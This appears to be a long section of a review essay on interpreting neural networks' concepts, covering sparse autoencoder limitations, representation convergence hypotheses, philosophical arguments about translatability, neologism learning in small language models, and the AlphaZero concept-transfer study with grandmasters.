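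A sensible-looking label is weak evidence that the network has the concept, even when the label scores well. Suppose a feature responds to percent signs, which appear almost only in financial news in the test passages. The label "financial news" will score well on those passages but fail on a chemistry textbook. Šekrst and Geld note that the OpenAI researchers who first automated labelling, in 2023, warned of this problem. Gerasimov and colleagues also cite a finding that autoencoders trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, can still get plausible labels.

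### Different dictionaries for the same network

A dictionary that lists a network's real features would need a unique and complete set of units, none of which could break down into smaller ones, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025). Sparse autoencoders seem to fail all three requirements, although many researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would list the real features.

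When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, a feature often splits. A feature for mathematics may become separate features for algebra and geometry. This is fairly harmless, because people also use both general and specific words. Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries only split old features or also contain new ones by moving features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some features made the reconstruction worse, because the smaller dictionary already covered the same information and it was now included twice. Others improved the reconstruction, because they added information the smaller dictionary lacked.

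Larger dictionaries also combine features. Imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries can list each property separately and represent a blue square with two entries, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine entries can list every combination and represent the blue square with one. The penalty favours the nine entries, even though a person could learn the six words much more easily and also use them to describe a new pairing. Leask and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2 when they trained a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary. The second autoencoder split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and suggest trying several to see which suits the task.

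A more troublesome effect is absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* by studying spelling, where the right answer is always known. One feature in a dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 model responds to words that start with S, but not to "short", even though the model can spell that word. Instead, a feature that responds to forms of "short" carries the information about the first letter. Its direction includes a small component of "starts with S", and the feature is about five times as active. After the researchers removed that component, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling.

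The penalty explains this as well. "Short" always starts with S, so using one feature for both facts incurs a smaller penalty than using two. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. When the features appeared independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one appeared only alongside another, the autoencoder's version of the more general feature stayed off whenever the specific one was active. They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it got worse as dictionaries became larger and sparser.

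A person who labelled the first feature "starts with S" would have looked at its strongest examples, which all start with S, and so would not have seen the exceptions. A feature labelled "deception" that a safety team relied on could have similar gaps. Chanin and colleagues got better results from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled words. So the model has a usable direction for "starts with S", but the dictionary doesn't capture it cleanly. However, a probe only finds concepts that people already thought to look for.

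### Results that change with the random seed

A sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers set by a seed. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs that differed only in their seeds and matched up the features. They counted two features as the same if both their directions and the weights that switch them on had a cosine of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30% had a match. For a smaller model, Pythia 160M, 42% did, and even after nine runs, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in no other.

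Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.865. The most similar feature in the other run involved characters inside longer, often foreign, words. A researcher who had trained only the dictionary from that other run might never have thought of a word for the first feature.

Gerasimov and colleagues report more encouraging results. Across their 96 GPT-2 dictionaries, a feature had on average about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Their dictionaries were smaller, though, and Paulo and Belrose had found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow. Most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The stable features also had more useful labels,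 which more often involved phrases, grammatical roles and broader meanings. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, against 11% for stable ones.

Unstable features differ from run to run, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that they span much the same region of activation space each time. Similarly, two surveyors can describe the same field using different axes, one measuring distances north and east, the other north-east and north-west. The region might be worth naming even if no single direction inside it is. But its effective dimension is around 60% of the whole space, so the name would not be very informative.

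Dictionaries for other kinds of network vary too. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that solve physics equations and finds that matched features from different runs have an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, meaning they point roughly 70 degrees apart. But its measure of where causal effects are concentrated stayed stable even when the physics networks themselves were retrained. People could therefore say which part of the network matters before they agree on what to call it.

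Researchers have proposed several ways to make dictionaries more repeatable, but these methods are easy to test badly. One method ties features to typical data points. According to *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), it appeared stable because both runs started from the same points. Gerasimov and colleagues had more success by pooling features from many runs and starting new dictionaries from the ones that reappeared most often. This made the features more stable with no apparent loss of accuracy.

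*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that a method that gives different features on every run cannot be reliably finding the true ones, if there are any. But repeatability is not enough, because absorption comes from the sparsity penalty rather than the random seed. Many runs could therefore agree on a feature with the same kind of gap in the cases it covers.

Whether features match human concepts also depends on how much text the autoencoder processes at once. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes preliminary work in which researchers averaged a model's activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the autoencoder. In one test exchange, the model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary features were mostly about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature was about wrong answers to number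 puzzles, which is closer to how a person would describe the exchange. A model acting as judge preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description 77% of the time, but they were worse for picking a given turn out of ten (74%, against 95% for the ordinary features).

### What the dictionaries leave out

Even a good dictionary doesn't rebuild activations exactly. Researchers usually measure how close it comes by reporting the explained variance. They divide the reconstruction's average squared error by the error from always guessing the average activation, then subtract the result from 1. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and the constant guess scores 0. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance, so the dictionaries missed up to 35% of it.

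There is no general figure, partly because the figure depends on the text a dictionary is trained on. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that dictionaries trained on a single domain explained about 15 to 20% more variance in that domain than general-purpose ones for the same models. People who care only about medical answers, for example, might therefore do better with a dictionary trained on medical text.

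Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the missing part in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. A simple linear formula could predict about half of the error from the original activation, which suggests that the error is not just noise. They think the other half may be different in kind. Larger dictionaries mostly reconstructed the same passages poorly as smaller ones did, so adding entries may not be enough. As with the boiler valve, the percentage missing does not show whether the missing part matters.

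### Whether networks arrive at the same categories

So far the disagreements have been between dictionaries for one network. They could come from the tool, and the network might still divide up the world much as people do. One reason to hope so is that networks and people learn about the same world. If that world has a structure that any good learner will find, many of our words should already fit.

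The best-known version is the Platonic representation hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from pictures and another from text. To test this, they took 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model placed closest to it, and for its caption, the ten others that a language model placed closest. They then measured the share of neighbours that the two lists had in common. Stronger language models shared more neighbours with the vision models.

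Koepke, Zverev and colleagues argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that this evidence is much weaker than it looks. With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car, and both models will pick it. With millions of pictures, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, so the models share something, but they agree on less than 1% of close neighbours. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

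The agreement persisted when Koepke and colleagues set the neighbourhood at 1% of all the pictures, so that it grew with the collection. They conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but organise the details differently. Longer captions increased the agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words. Among recent language models, the agreement has also stopped rising with capability, at least when capability is measured by reasoning tests. The rise partly continues on two measures closer to the original ones.

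*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) also found that some similarity scores rise with a network's size even when there is no real similarity. Activations with more numbers look more alike by chance, and deeper networks give researchers more pairs of layers from which to report the highest score. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, measured the similarity that remained, and corrected for it. The correlation with language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for the neighbour score. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which things are near each other but not on how far apart things are.

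The two criticisms are harder to reconcile than they seem. Koepke and colleagues regard the "local" agreement that survived the correction as the same coarse overlap they found, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1%. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the correction itself can remove the overall trend, because it is applied to the best score over many layers. Whether models converge on an overall structure remains an open question.

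The coarse result is still useful for a vocabulary. Most capable networks probably contain something that words like "dog" and "car" can refer to. Fine distinctions may need separate words for vision and language models, though perhaps not for each language model. Koepke and colleagues found that when six language models ordered the images within a category based on long captions, their orderings were almost identical, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

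None of these scores compares a network with a person, and agreement between networks does not settle what their states mean. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a state occurs when an animal sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow in the dark. The state could mean "horse" and sometimes be mistaken, or it could mean "horse or cow in the dark" and always be right. A second animal with the same state would not help us decide. Feature labels have the same problem, and looking at what a state is used for seems a better way to resolve it than collecting more correlations.

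### Natural abstractions

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed since about 2021, is more directly about human concepts. It has three parts. The first is that most of the detail in a physical system makes no difference far away, so a short summary captures what matters there. The second is that many kinds of learner will find roughly the same summaries, and the third is that these summaries are the concepts people use every day. The temperature of a gas is a standard example of such a summary.

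Wentworth and David Lorell later gave conditions under which two learners must agree. Suppose that somebody flips a bent coin 2,000 times, and call the two halves of the record X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>. The coin's bias has two special properties. Once we know it, the first half gives no further information about the second. We can also work out the bias, near enough, from either half alone. Now suppose that one learner has a summary A with the first property, and another has a summary B with the second. B can be computed from X<sub>1</sub> and also from X<sub>2</sub>. But once we know A, the two halves are independent, so B would have to be independent of itself. That is possible only if B no longer varies, which means that A already determines B. If both summaries have both properties, each determines the other, and a translation between them is guaranteed. (Real cases satisfy the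 conditions only approximately, and the result then holds approximately.)

This is a good reason to expect some shared concepts, but the theorem does not show that a given feature or English word meets the conditions. "Weed" and "heirloom", for example, depend on what people want, not just on what the thing is like. The direct evidence is also patchy. Koepke and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found "Rosetta neurons", units in different vision models that respond to similar visual concepts. But while both kinds of network that learned modular addition placed the numbers on circles, as one might expect from the hypothesis, they used different methods to add them.

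### Patterns that predict but mean nothing to people

The clearest evidence that networks use categories people lack comes from image recognition. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues took a standard set of small photographs in ten classes and picked a new class at random for each one. They changed each photograph's pixels, by amounts too small for people to notice, until a trained network put it in the new class, and then relabelled it to match. A picture that everyone would call a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got about 63% right, compared with 10% for guessing.

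The network could not have learned this from the visible content of the training pictures, because the labels were chosen without regard to that content. It must have learned from the tiny changes, so similar patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs and help predict what is in them.

Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features, using "feature" for any measurement on an image, not for a direction in activation space. For two classes labeled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a measurement *f* is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) over images *x* is above zero, which means it tends to point to the right class. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an opponent makes the worst possible small change to every image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. People mostly rely on things like ears and legs, which small changes to pixels don't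 remove.

A change designed to fool one network often fools another that was trained separately. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to both networks having learned the same non-robust features. So networks can converge on features that are real and predictive but aren't human concepts, which complicates the argument from convergence.

In a 2020 article on these altered images, called adversarial examples, the philosopher Cameron Buckner asks whether such patterns are proper objects for science or artefacts of the way networks process images. A lens flare is an artefact in this sense because it comes from the camera, not the scene. Artefacts can still carry information. A photographer who knows how lenses work can use a flare to tell roughly where the sun was. Buckner argues that we need a theory of artefacts for deep learning before we can decide which patterns to trust.

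I don't think either answer makes the patterns impossible to name. People cannot see infrared light, but they can use the word "infrared" because instruments can detect it. A name for a non-robust pattern would need both an instrument and some connection to other things people know. Without that connection, it would only mean "whatever sets off this detector".

### Whether a network's concepts could be untranslatable

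Fazi (2021), in *Beyond Human*, makes the stronger claim that the abstractions of humans and of deep networks are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common standard for comparing them. In her example of a handwritten zero, a person sees something like a vertical oval, while a network detects complex patterns of lighter and darker pixels in the form of tables of numbers. The network builds these patterns into a representation that Fazi thinks no human would or could have abstracted. She argues that sharing an abstraction requires some common experience, and that people have none in common with a network. Researchers who try to translate a network's workings for its users may therefore find nothing to translate.

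The example shows that the two routes to "zero" differ, but not that people cannot follow the network's route. Nobody designed the modular addition network's method, and people don't add that way, yet Nanda and colleagues described it with school trigonometry. Chess grandmasters have also learned some unfamiliar concepts from the program AlphaZero, which is part of the case for coining new words. These few successes don't show that people can understand every network, but they are evidence against a barrier in principle to understanding them.

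Donald Davidson's 1974 essay *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* offers a more general reply. Davidson assumes that creatures with different conceptual schemes would have languages that cannot be translated into each other, and he asks what could show that an untranslatable language was a language at all. One answer is that it organises the world. But organising the world, like organising a cupboard, means arranging the things in it, so we would have to be able to pick out at least some of the same things. Another answer is that its sentences fit the facts, which only means that they are true. Davidson replies that we cannot understand truth in a language apart from translation. For example, we know that the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and "snow is white" is a translation of that sentence.

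Davidson argues that when translation partly fails, differences in concepts show up against a background of agreement, and we can usually explain them. For example, ketches and yawls are both two-masted sailing boats, but they differ in where the smaller mast stands. If a friend calls a passing ketch a yawl, she may have misjudged the mast's position, or she may use the word differently. We can find out which only by assuming that she is right about most other things.

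This counts against the strongest form of Fazi's claim. She describes the network's zero in terms of pixels, patterns and digits, which her readers can also pick out. She also accepts a weaker form, which Davidson's argument does not rule out. She cites Thomas Kuhn's distinction between translating a term and interpreting it. Modern chemistry has no equivalent for "phlogiston", the substance that burning things were once thought to give off, but a student can learn what chemists meant by it. A network's concept might likewise have no English equivalent and still be learnable.

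Davidson's argument also has limits when applied to a network. It is about speakers, whose sentences we interpret by asking what they hold true and in what circumstances. An activation is not a sentence that anyone holds true. Someone could accept Davidson's whole argument, deny that a network has any conceptual scheme, and still be unable to describe what the network computes. His method also relies on circumstances that both speaker and interpreter can notice, and nobody notices the pixel changes that Ilyas and colleagues made.

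Davidson's argument also sets no limit on how long a translation can be. It concerns whether a translation exists, not whether a person could learn or use it. A correct account of one feature, with all its exceptions, might run to a thousand pages and still count as a translation for his purposes.

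## Making new words for concepts that people lack

When a description is too long to use, people often invent a word. "Doomscrolling" replaced a phrase like "compulsively reading bad news on a phone" and made the habit easier to discuss. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that researchers should do the same for neural networks. They use "neologism" to mean a new word for a concept that existing words do not name concisely. Some would let people give a model more precise instructions, and others would let people learn concepts that only the model has.

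### What people and machines each have concepts for

The argument starts from a diagram of two overlapping circles, H for the concepts humans have and M for the concepts machines have. Researchers who look for "sentiment" or "truth" inside a network are searching the overlap, M ∩ H. The overlap can be large. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the internals of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. But Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect even the concepts in the overlap to differ on close inspection, and they are more interested in M − H, the concepts that machines have and people lack.

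Their example of M − H is a move in Go. In 2016 another DeepMind program, AlphaGo, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators, and the program went on to win the game and the match. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim suggest that AlphaGo had recognised a general pattern that players had no concept for.

This is only a guess, because a single move has other possible explanations. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) lists three possible sources of superhuman skill: more computing power, new ways of reasoning with familiar knowledge, and knowledge that people don't have. AlphaGo could have found move 37 by looking further ahead than Lee, without using any concept that he lacked. Showing that it used such a concept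 would require finding the same pattern behind good moves in other positions, which Schut and colleagues tried to do in chess.

A useful new word also needs the right level of detail. A word for the exact position of every chair around one table would hardly ever apply, while "thing" applies to everything and so conveys very little. A complete record of a network's calculations is likewise too detailed, and "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a better position" may be true but is too vague to predict a move. Hewitt and colleagues place neologisms between circuits and behaviour in level of detail. They expect words to stay at that level through use, because people stop using words that are too narrow or too broad. But that process involves many speakers over many years, and a word that a laboratory coins for one network hasn't gone through it.

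New words might also stop researchers from assuming that a network's concepts match human ones. In 2017, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call the neuron's concept sentiment<sub>M</sub>, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways that nobody has worked out. The subscript is useful if it makes someone look for those differences, but otherwise readers will soon learn to skip it.

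Finally, people have to be able to learn the concept. Hewitt and colleagues borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a zone between what a learner can do alone and what she can do with help. For example, a child who cannot yet multiply will not learn what "derivative" means, even from a good definition.

### Whether people could do without new words

Hewitt and colleagues argue that people need a short name for a concept before they can easily use it in a larger thought. They are answering the objection that English already has enough words, because people can describe any new concept by combining old ones. They accept that such a description may exist for every concept. But without the word "house", a speaker would have to explain what she meant each time and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

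This is a good argument for abbreviations, but it leaves open whether new words let people understand anything they could not understand before. A stronger reply is that people can learn a word before anyone can define it, as children learn "dog" by seeing dogs. If nobody can describe a network's concept, it may be best to start by collecting examples and giving them a name, even if the definition comes much later.

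Other people expect the problem to go away as models improve. Language models once struggled to write a coherent paragraph and now write good code and emails, so M ∩ H has grown quickly. Hewitt and colleagues reply that adversarial examples, like the altered photographs of dogs, will probably persist, and they think that machines that outperform people will widen the gap. But better performance doesn't necessarily widen it, since a machine can outperform people just by computing more.

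*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) offers some direct evidence from a chess network with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could read human concepts, such as control of the centre, from the network's early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50 to 65% in the deeper layers. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may have discarded information that the network no longer needs to choose a move. The study also compared layers within one network, not small and large networks.

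Both sides could be right about scale, because the set of concepts a model shares with people (M ∩ H) and the set only the model has (M − H) can grow at the same time. A student who becomes a physicist shares more and more concepts with her old schoolteacher, and she also learns more and more that the teacher lacks.

A third alternative is an exhaustive map of a network's circuits and features, with the function of each. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that anyone could make one for a large model. They add that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm, *C. elegans*, and still don't properly understand the worm. It's also unclear whether the map should show layers, circuits, single units or even the silicon, and sparse autoencoders trained on the same network can find different features.

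These are good reasons to think a map would not be enough, but researchers may still need parts of one. Hewitt and colleagues admit that neologisms do not solve the problem of faithfulness. They propose to count a word as a success if people can do something useful with it, such as control the model, but a word could pass that test without being faithful.

### Teaching a word to a model

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also proposed neologism learning, a method for making such words. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested it more fully on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google.

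To add a word, the researchers give the model a new embedding, the list of numbers it looks up for a token. The new embedding starts as a copy of the one for an unrelated word, such as "accurate", and training changes only this embedding.

They then collect training examples. Each has a question with a request at the end, such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" is the new word. It also has two answers, one that shows the concept and one that the model would normally give. The training program adjusts the new embedding, E<sub>c</sub>, to minimise the average of a loss over all the examples:

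min<sub>E<sub>c</sub></sub> average of L(*x*, *y*<sup>+</sup>, *y*<sup>−</sup>)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*<sup>+</sup> is the answer that shows the concept and *y*<sup>−</sup> is the normal answer. The loss falls when *y*<sup>+</sup> becomes more likely, both on its own and relative to *y*<sup>−</sup>. Everything the model learns about the word is stored in that one list of numbers. If a prompt doesn't contain the word, the model behaves exactly as it did before.

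The examples never define the word, so its meaning must come from the answers that follow it. Hewitt and colleagues cite the linguist J. R. Firth, who held that a word's contexts define its meaning.

They trained words for seven simple concepts, using 700 questions for each, and tested them on 100 other questions. They measured how much of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples each word closed:

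gap closed = (score with the word − normal score) / (score of the examples − normal score)

For example, Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the examples for the single-sentence word averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of this gap, bringing the answers down to about two sentences. A score above 100% means the model went further than the examples did.

The words closed 92% of the gap on average. The word for long answers closed only 36%, while the other six each closed at least 95%. A simpler loss that only rewarded answers showing the concept lowered the average to 70%. More capable models may not need the training. In a test on five of the concepts that replaced training with ten examples in the prompt, Gemma closed 46% of the gap and the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 96%.

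### Asking the model what the word means

Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma what its new words meant, a method they call self-verbalization. The training had not included any descriptions of the words, but some of the replies made sense. Gemma had learned one word from examples of incorrect answers, and it wrote that answers of this kind showed "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers" and were like "a digital shrug".

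A reply can be plausible but made up, so the researchers checked the replies with what they call plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the model's own description of it and measured how much of the behaviour remained. For short descriptions, they asked the model for synonyms. For longer ones, they asked it twelve questions and had Gemini 2.5 Flash condense the answers into one instruction. The table shows how much of the gap each version closed.

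| Concept | New word | Long definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The 83% for long definitions probably overstates how well the model can describe what it has learned. Each of the twelve questions also asked for an answer in the style of the new word, so the model could show the behaviour while describing it, and Gemini could infer the behaviour from that example. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with the word for frequent use of "like". Gemini's instruction for that word specifies frequent use of "like", but also a "solitary, introspective, and slightly awkward tone", which the training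 examples did not require.

The odd tone probably comes from the starting point of the training. Training for that word began from the embedding of "single", and Gemma gave the synonyms "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The word for short answers began from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". So some of these synonyms may describe the starting word instead of the concept that the new word acquired. Repeating the training from several unrelated words would show how much the synonyms depend on the starting word.

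Plug-in evaluation also measures only what a description makes the model do. The definition of the wrong-answer word scored 127%, but that doesn't make it more accurate than the word. The definition includes instructions to reply with things like random words or strings of characters, which probably produce worse answers than the ones in the examples.

### A word that shortens answers for no obvious reason

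One of the stranger synonyms was "lack". When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers, it falsely replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and its list included "no", "absence", "void" and "lack". Adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closed about 65% of the gap to the length of the training examples. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4, although that model had never been trained on the new word.

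Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that has much the same effect on a model as the new word but seems odd or unrelated to people. Another is "unrivaled", which moves a model's answers a quarter of the way to flattery when a prompt asks for an "unrivaled" answer. Neither word is completely mysterious. A person asked for "a lack answer" might guess that something should be missing, but would be unlikely to guess that a recipe should stop after four sentences. The two models that responded to "lack" both come from Google, so the result does not show that other companies' models would do the same.

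This case is a problem for anyone who hopes that people and models already share the meanings of English words. Gemma presumably uses "lack" normally in most sentences, so a long conversation might never reveal the difference. If a friend calls a ketch a yawl, people can look at the boat and check the mast, but they can't check what Gemma means in the same way. People may need to test even familiar words before relying on them to describe a model.

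The case also shows that a description can do well in plug-in evaluation and still mislead people. Defining the new word as "lack" works on the model, but someone who learned that definition would probably expect the wrong kind of answer. Finding out whether a definition helps ordinary users predict a model requires separate experiments on people.

### New words in combination

A word is more useful if it combines with others. When Hewitt and colleagues trained each new word with a single form of request, prompts containing two of the words closed 52% of the gap on average. Training with more varied requests raised this to 76%.

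They also trained three words together. The first meant that an answer was short, the second that it was full of numbers, and the third that Gemini would give it a higher probability than a reference answer. The third is closer to a machine concept, since people have no feel for which answers Gemini would give a high probability. Using the third word in a prompt produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for including a handful of examples instead. For answers that were both short and full of numbers, the examples did slightly better than the new words. The method seems to help most when a concept is hard to convey in other ways.

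Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) had less success combining new words in another small model, Mistral 7B (*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*). Their word for answers under 50 words closed 95.5% of the gap, and their word for child-friendly answers closed 69.2%. With both words in the prompt, the figures fell to 84.5% and 23.4%. A plain English instruction did about as well as the first word (94.8%) and better than the second (85.7%). That isn't surprising, because English already has words for "short" and "suitable for children". Experiments with such concepts can't show that anyone needs a new word, even if the model learns it.

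Mistral also made up words. When asked about child-friendly answers, it produced "poornessily", which it defined as making things simple and easy for everyone to understand. The new token had appeared only in prompts during training, so the model was never trained to write it. Park and colleagues suspect that this is why it produced garbled words instead.

Later work tries to remove these limits. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains a word using questions about the trait it names, and trains the model to write the word as well as read it. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) represents skills as new tokens, in the hope that a frozen model can combine them as it combines ordinary words.

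Nearly all these words convey a human concept to a model. In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues also tried a word that would convey a model's concept to people. They had a Gemma model score its own answers and trained a word, good<sub>M</sub>, on the contrast between the highest-scored and lowest-scored answers. The model wrote an effusive recipe when asked for an "extremely good<sub>M</sub>" response about tiramisu, but refused and warned about hazardous ingredients when asked for an "extremely not good<sub>M</sub>" one. The answers it had scored lowest were often refusals. The difference in average scores was modest, at 3.8 versus 3.2 out of 5. People who read enough of these answers might learn what the model rates highly, but the researchers did not test this.

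### How researchers found new concepts in AlphaZero

The AlphaZero study tested whether people could learn from a machine. AlphaZero chooses its moves by combining a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. For each position, the search produces a preferred line of play and many lines that it rates lower. Schut and colleagues looked for directions in the network's activations that separate the preferred line from the lower-rated ones.

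Let **z**<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> be the activation after *t* moves of the preferred line, and **z**<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> the activation after *t* moves of a worse one. The researchers looked for a vector **v**, with few non-zero entries, such that at every step

**v** · **z**<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ **v** · **z**<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup>

If such a vector stands for a concept, the concept is at least as strong all along the preferred line as it is along the other. When a plan works by avoiding something, the concept is at most as strong along the preferred line. The search for concepts started from positions in AlphaZero's own games rather than from a list of chess ideas. In these positions, two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, favoured different moves. The stronger version presumably learned whatever accounts for the difference late in its training.

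Most of the resulting vectors were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether each vector could be taught. For each one, they collected prototypes, which are positions where the vector separates the preferred line from a worse one. They then took a student, an early version of AlphaZero that chose the finished program's move in fewer than 20% of the positions, and trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these improved much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors.

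However, the students that trained on prototypes also did better on random positions, so some of what they learned was not specific to the concept. Prototypes may simply be good material for learning chess.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers found the main directions in the network's activations for positions from AlphaZero's games, and did the same for positions from grandmasters' games. A concept passed if the AlphaZero directions could reconstruct its vector more accurately than the same number of grandmaster directions, for every number the researchers tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters.

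A concept that passes is unusual in the games people have played, at least as AlphaZero's network represents those games, but people may already know it. A grandmaster might know an idea well and seldom get the chance, or have the courage, to use it.

### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of a world championship title. Each first tried to solve a set of puzzles built from prototypes of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

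| Grandmaster | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51, or from 25% to 47%. Results improved for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but eight gains, three ties and two losses in whole puzzles seem to imply at least 0.3. With a standard error of 0.3, the gain would still be larger than chance usually produces, but by a much smaller margin.

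The study had only four players, and the researchers call it a proof of concept. A bigger weakness is that it had no control group of grandmasters who spent the same time studying AlphaZero's play in random positions, although the AI students had that comparison. The players may have learned particular concepts, or they may just have got used to the kind of move AlphaZero tends to choose. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves, but think this is less likely with players who routinely search for such moves. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, and with about four per concept in each test, a few easy ones could change the scores a lot.

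*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, raises a different doubt. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where Black can attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The detour draws the pawn to h6, which weakens the black king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out better, but would be lost if the pawn were not on h6.

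Provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess. The post suggests that grandmasters often know the relevant concept and see it in the position, but reject the move because they miss something when calculating. If so, the players' first answers were limited by their calculation rather than by a missing concept. Their improvement is slight evidence against this explanation, since studying a dozen solutions is unlikely to make a world-class player calculate better. But studying them could lead her to calculate moves she would previously have dismissed.

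### Whether they gained a concept or a skill

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one agent can pass to another to help it solve a task. By this definition, a player who solves more of the puzzles that illustrate a concept has learned it, even if she can't describe it. The study gave players examples without labels, to avoid needing a common language between people and AlphaZero. It is therefore better evidence that people can learn from a network than that new words help them do it.

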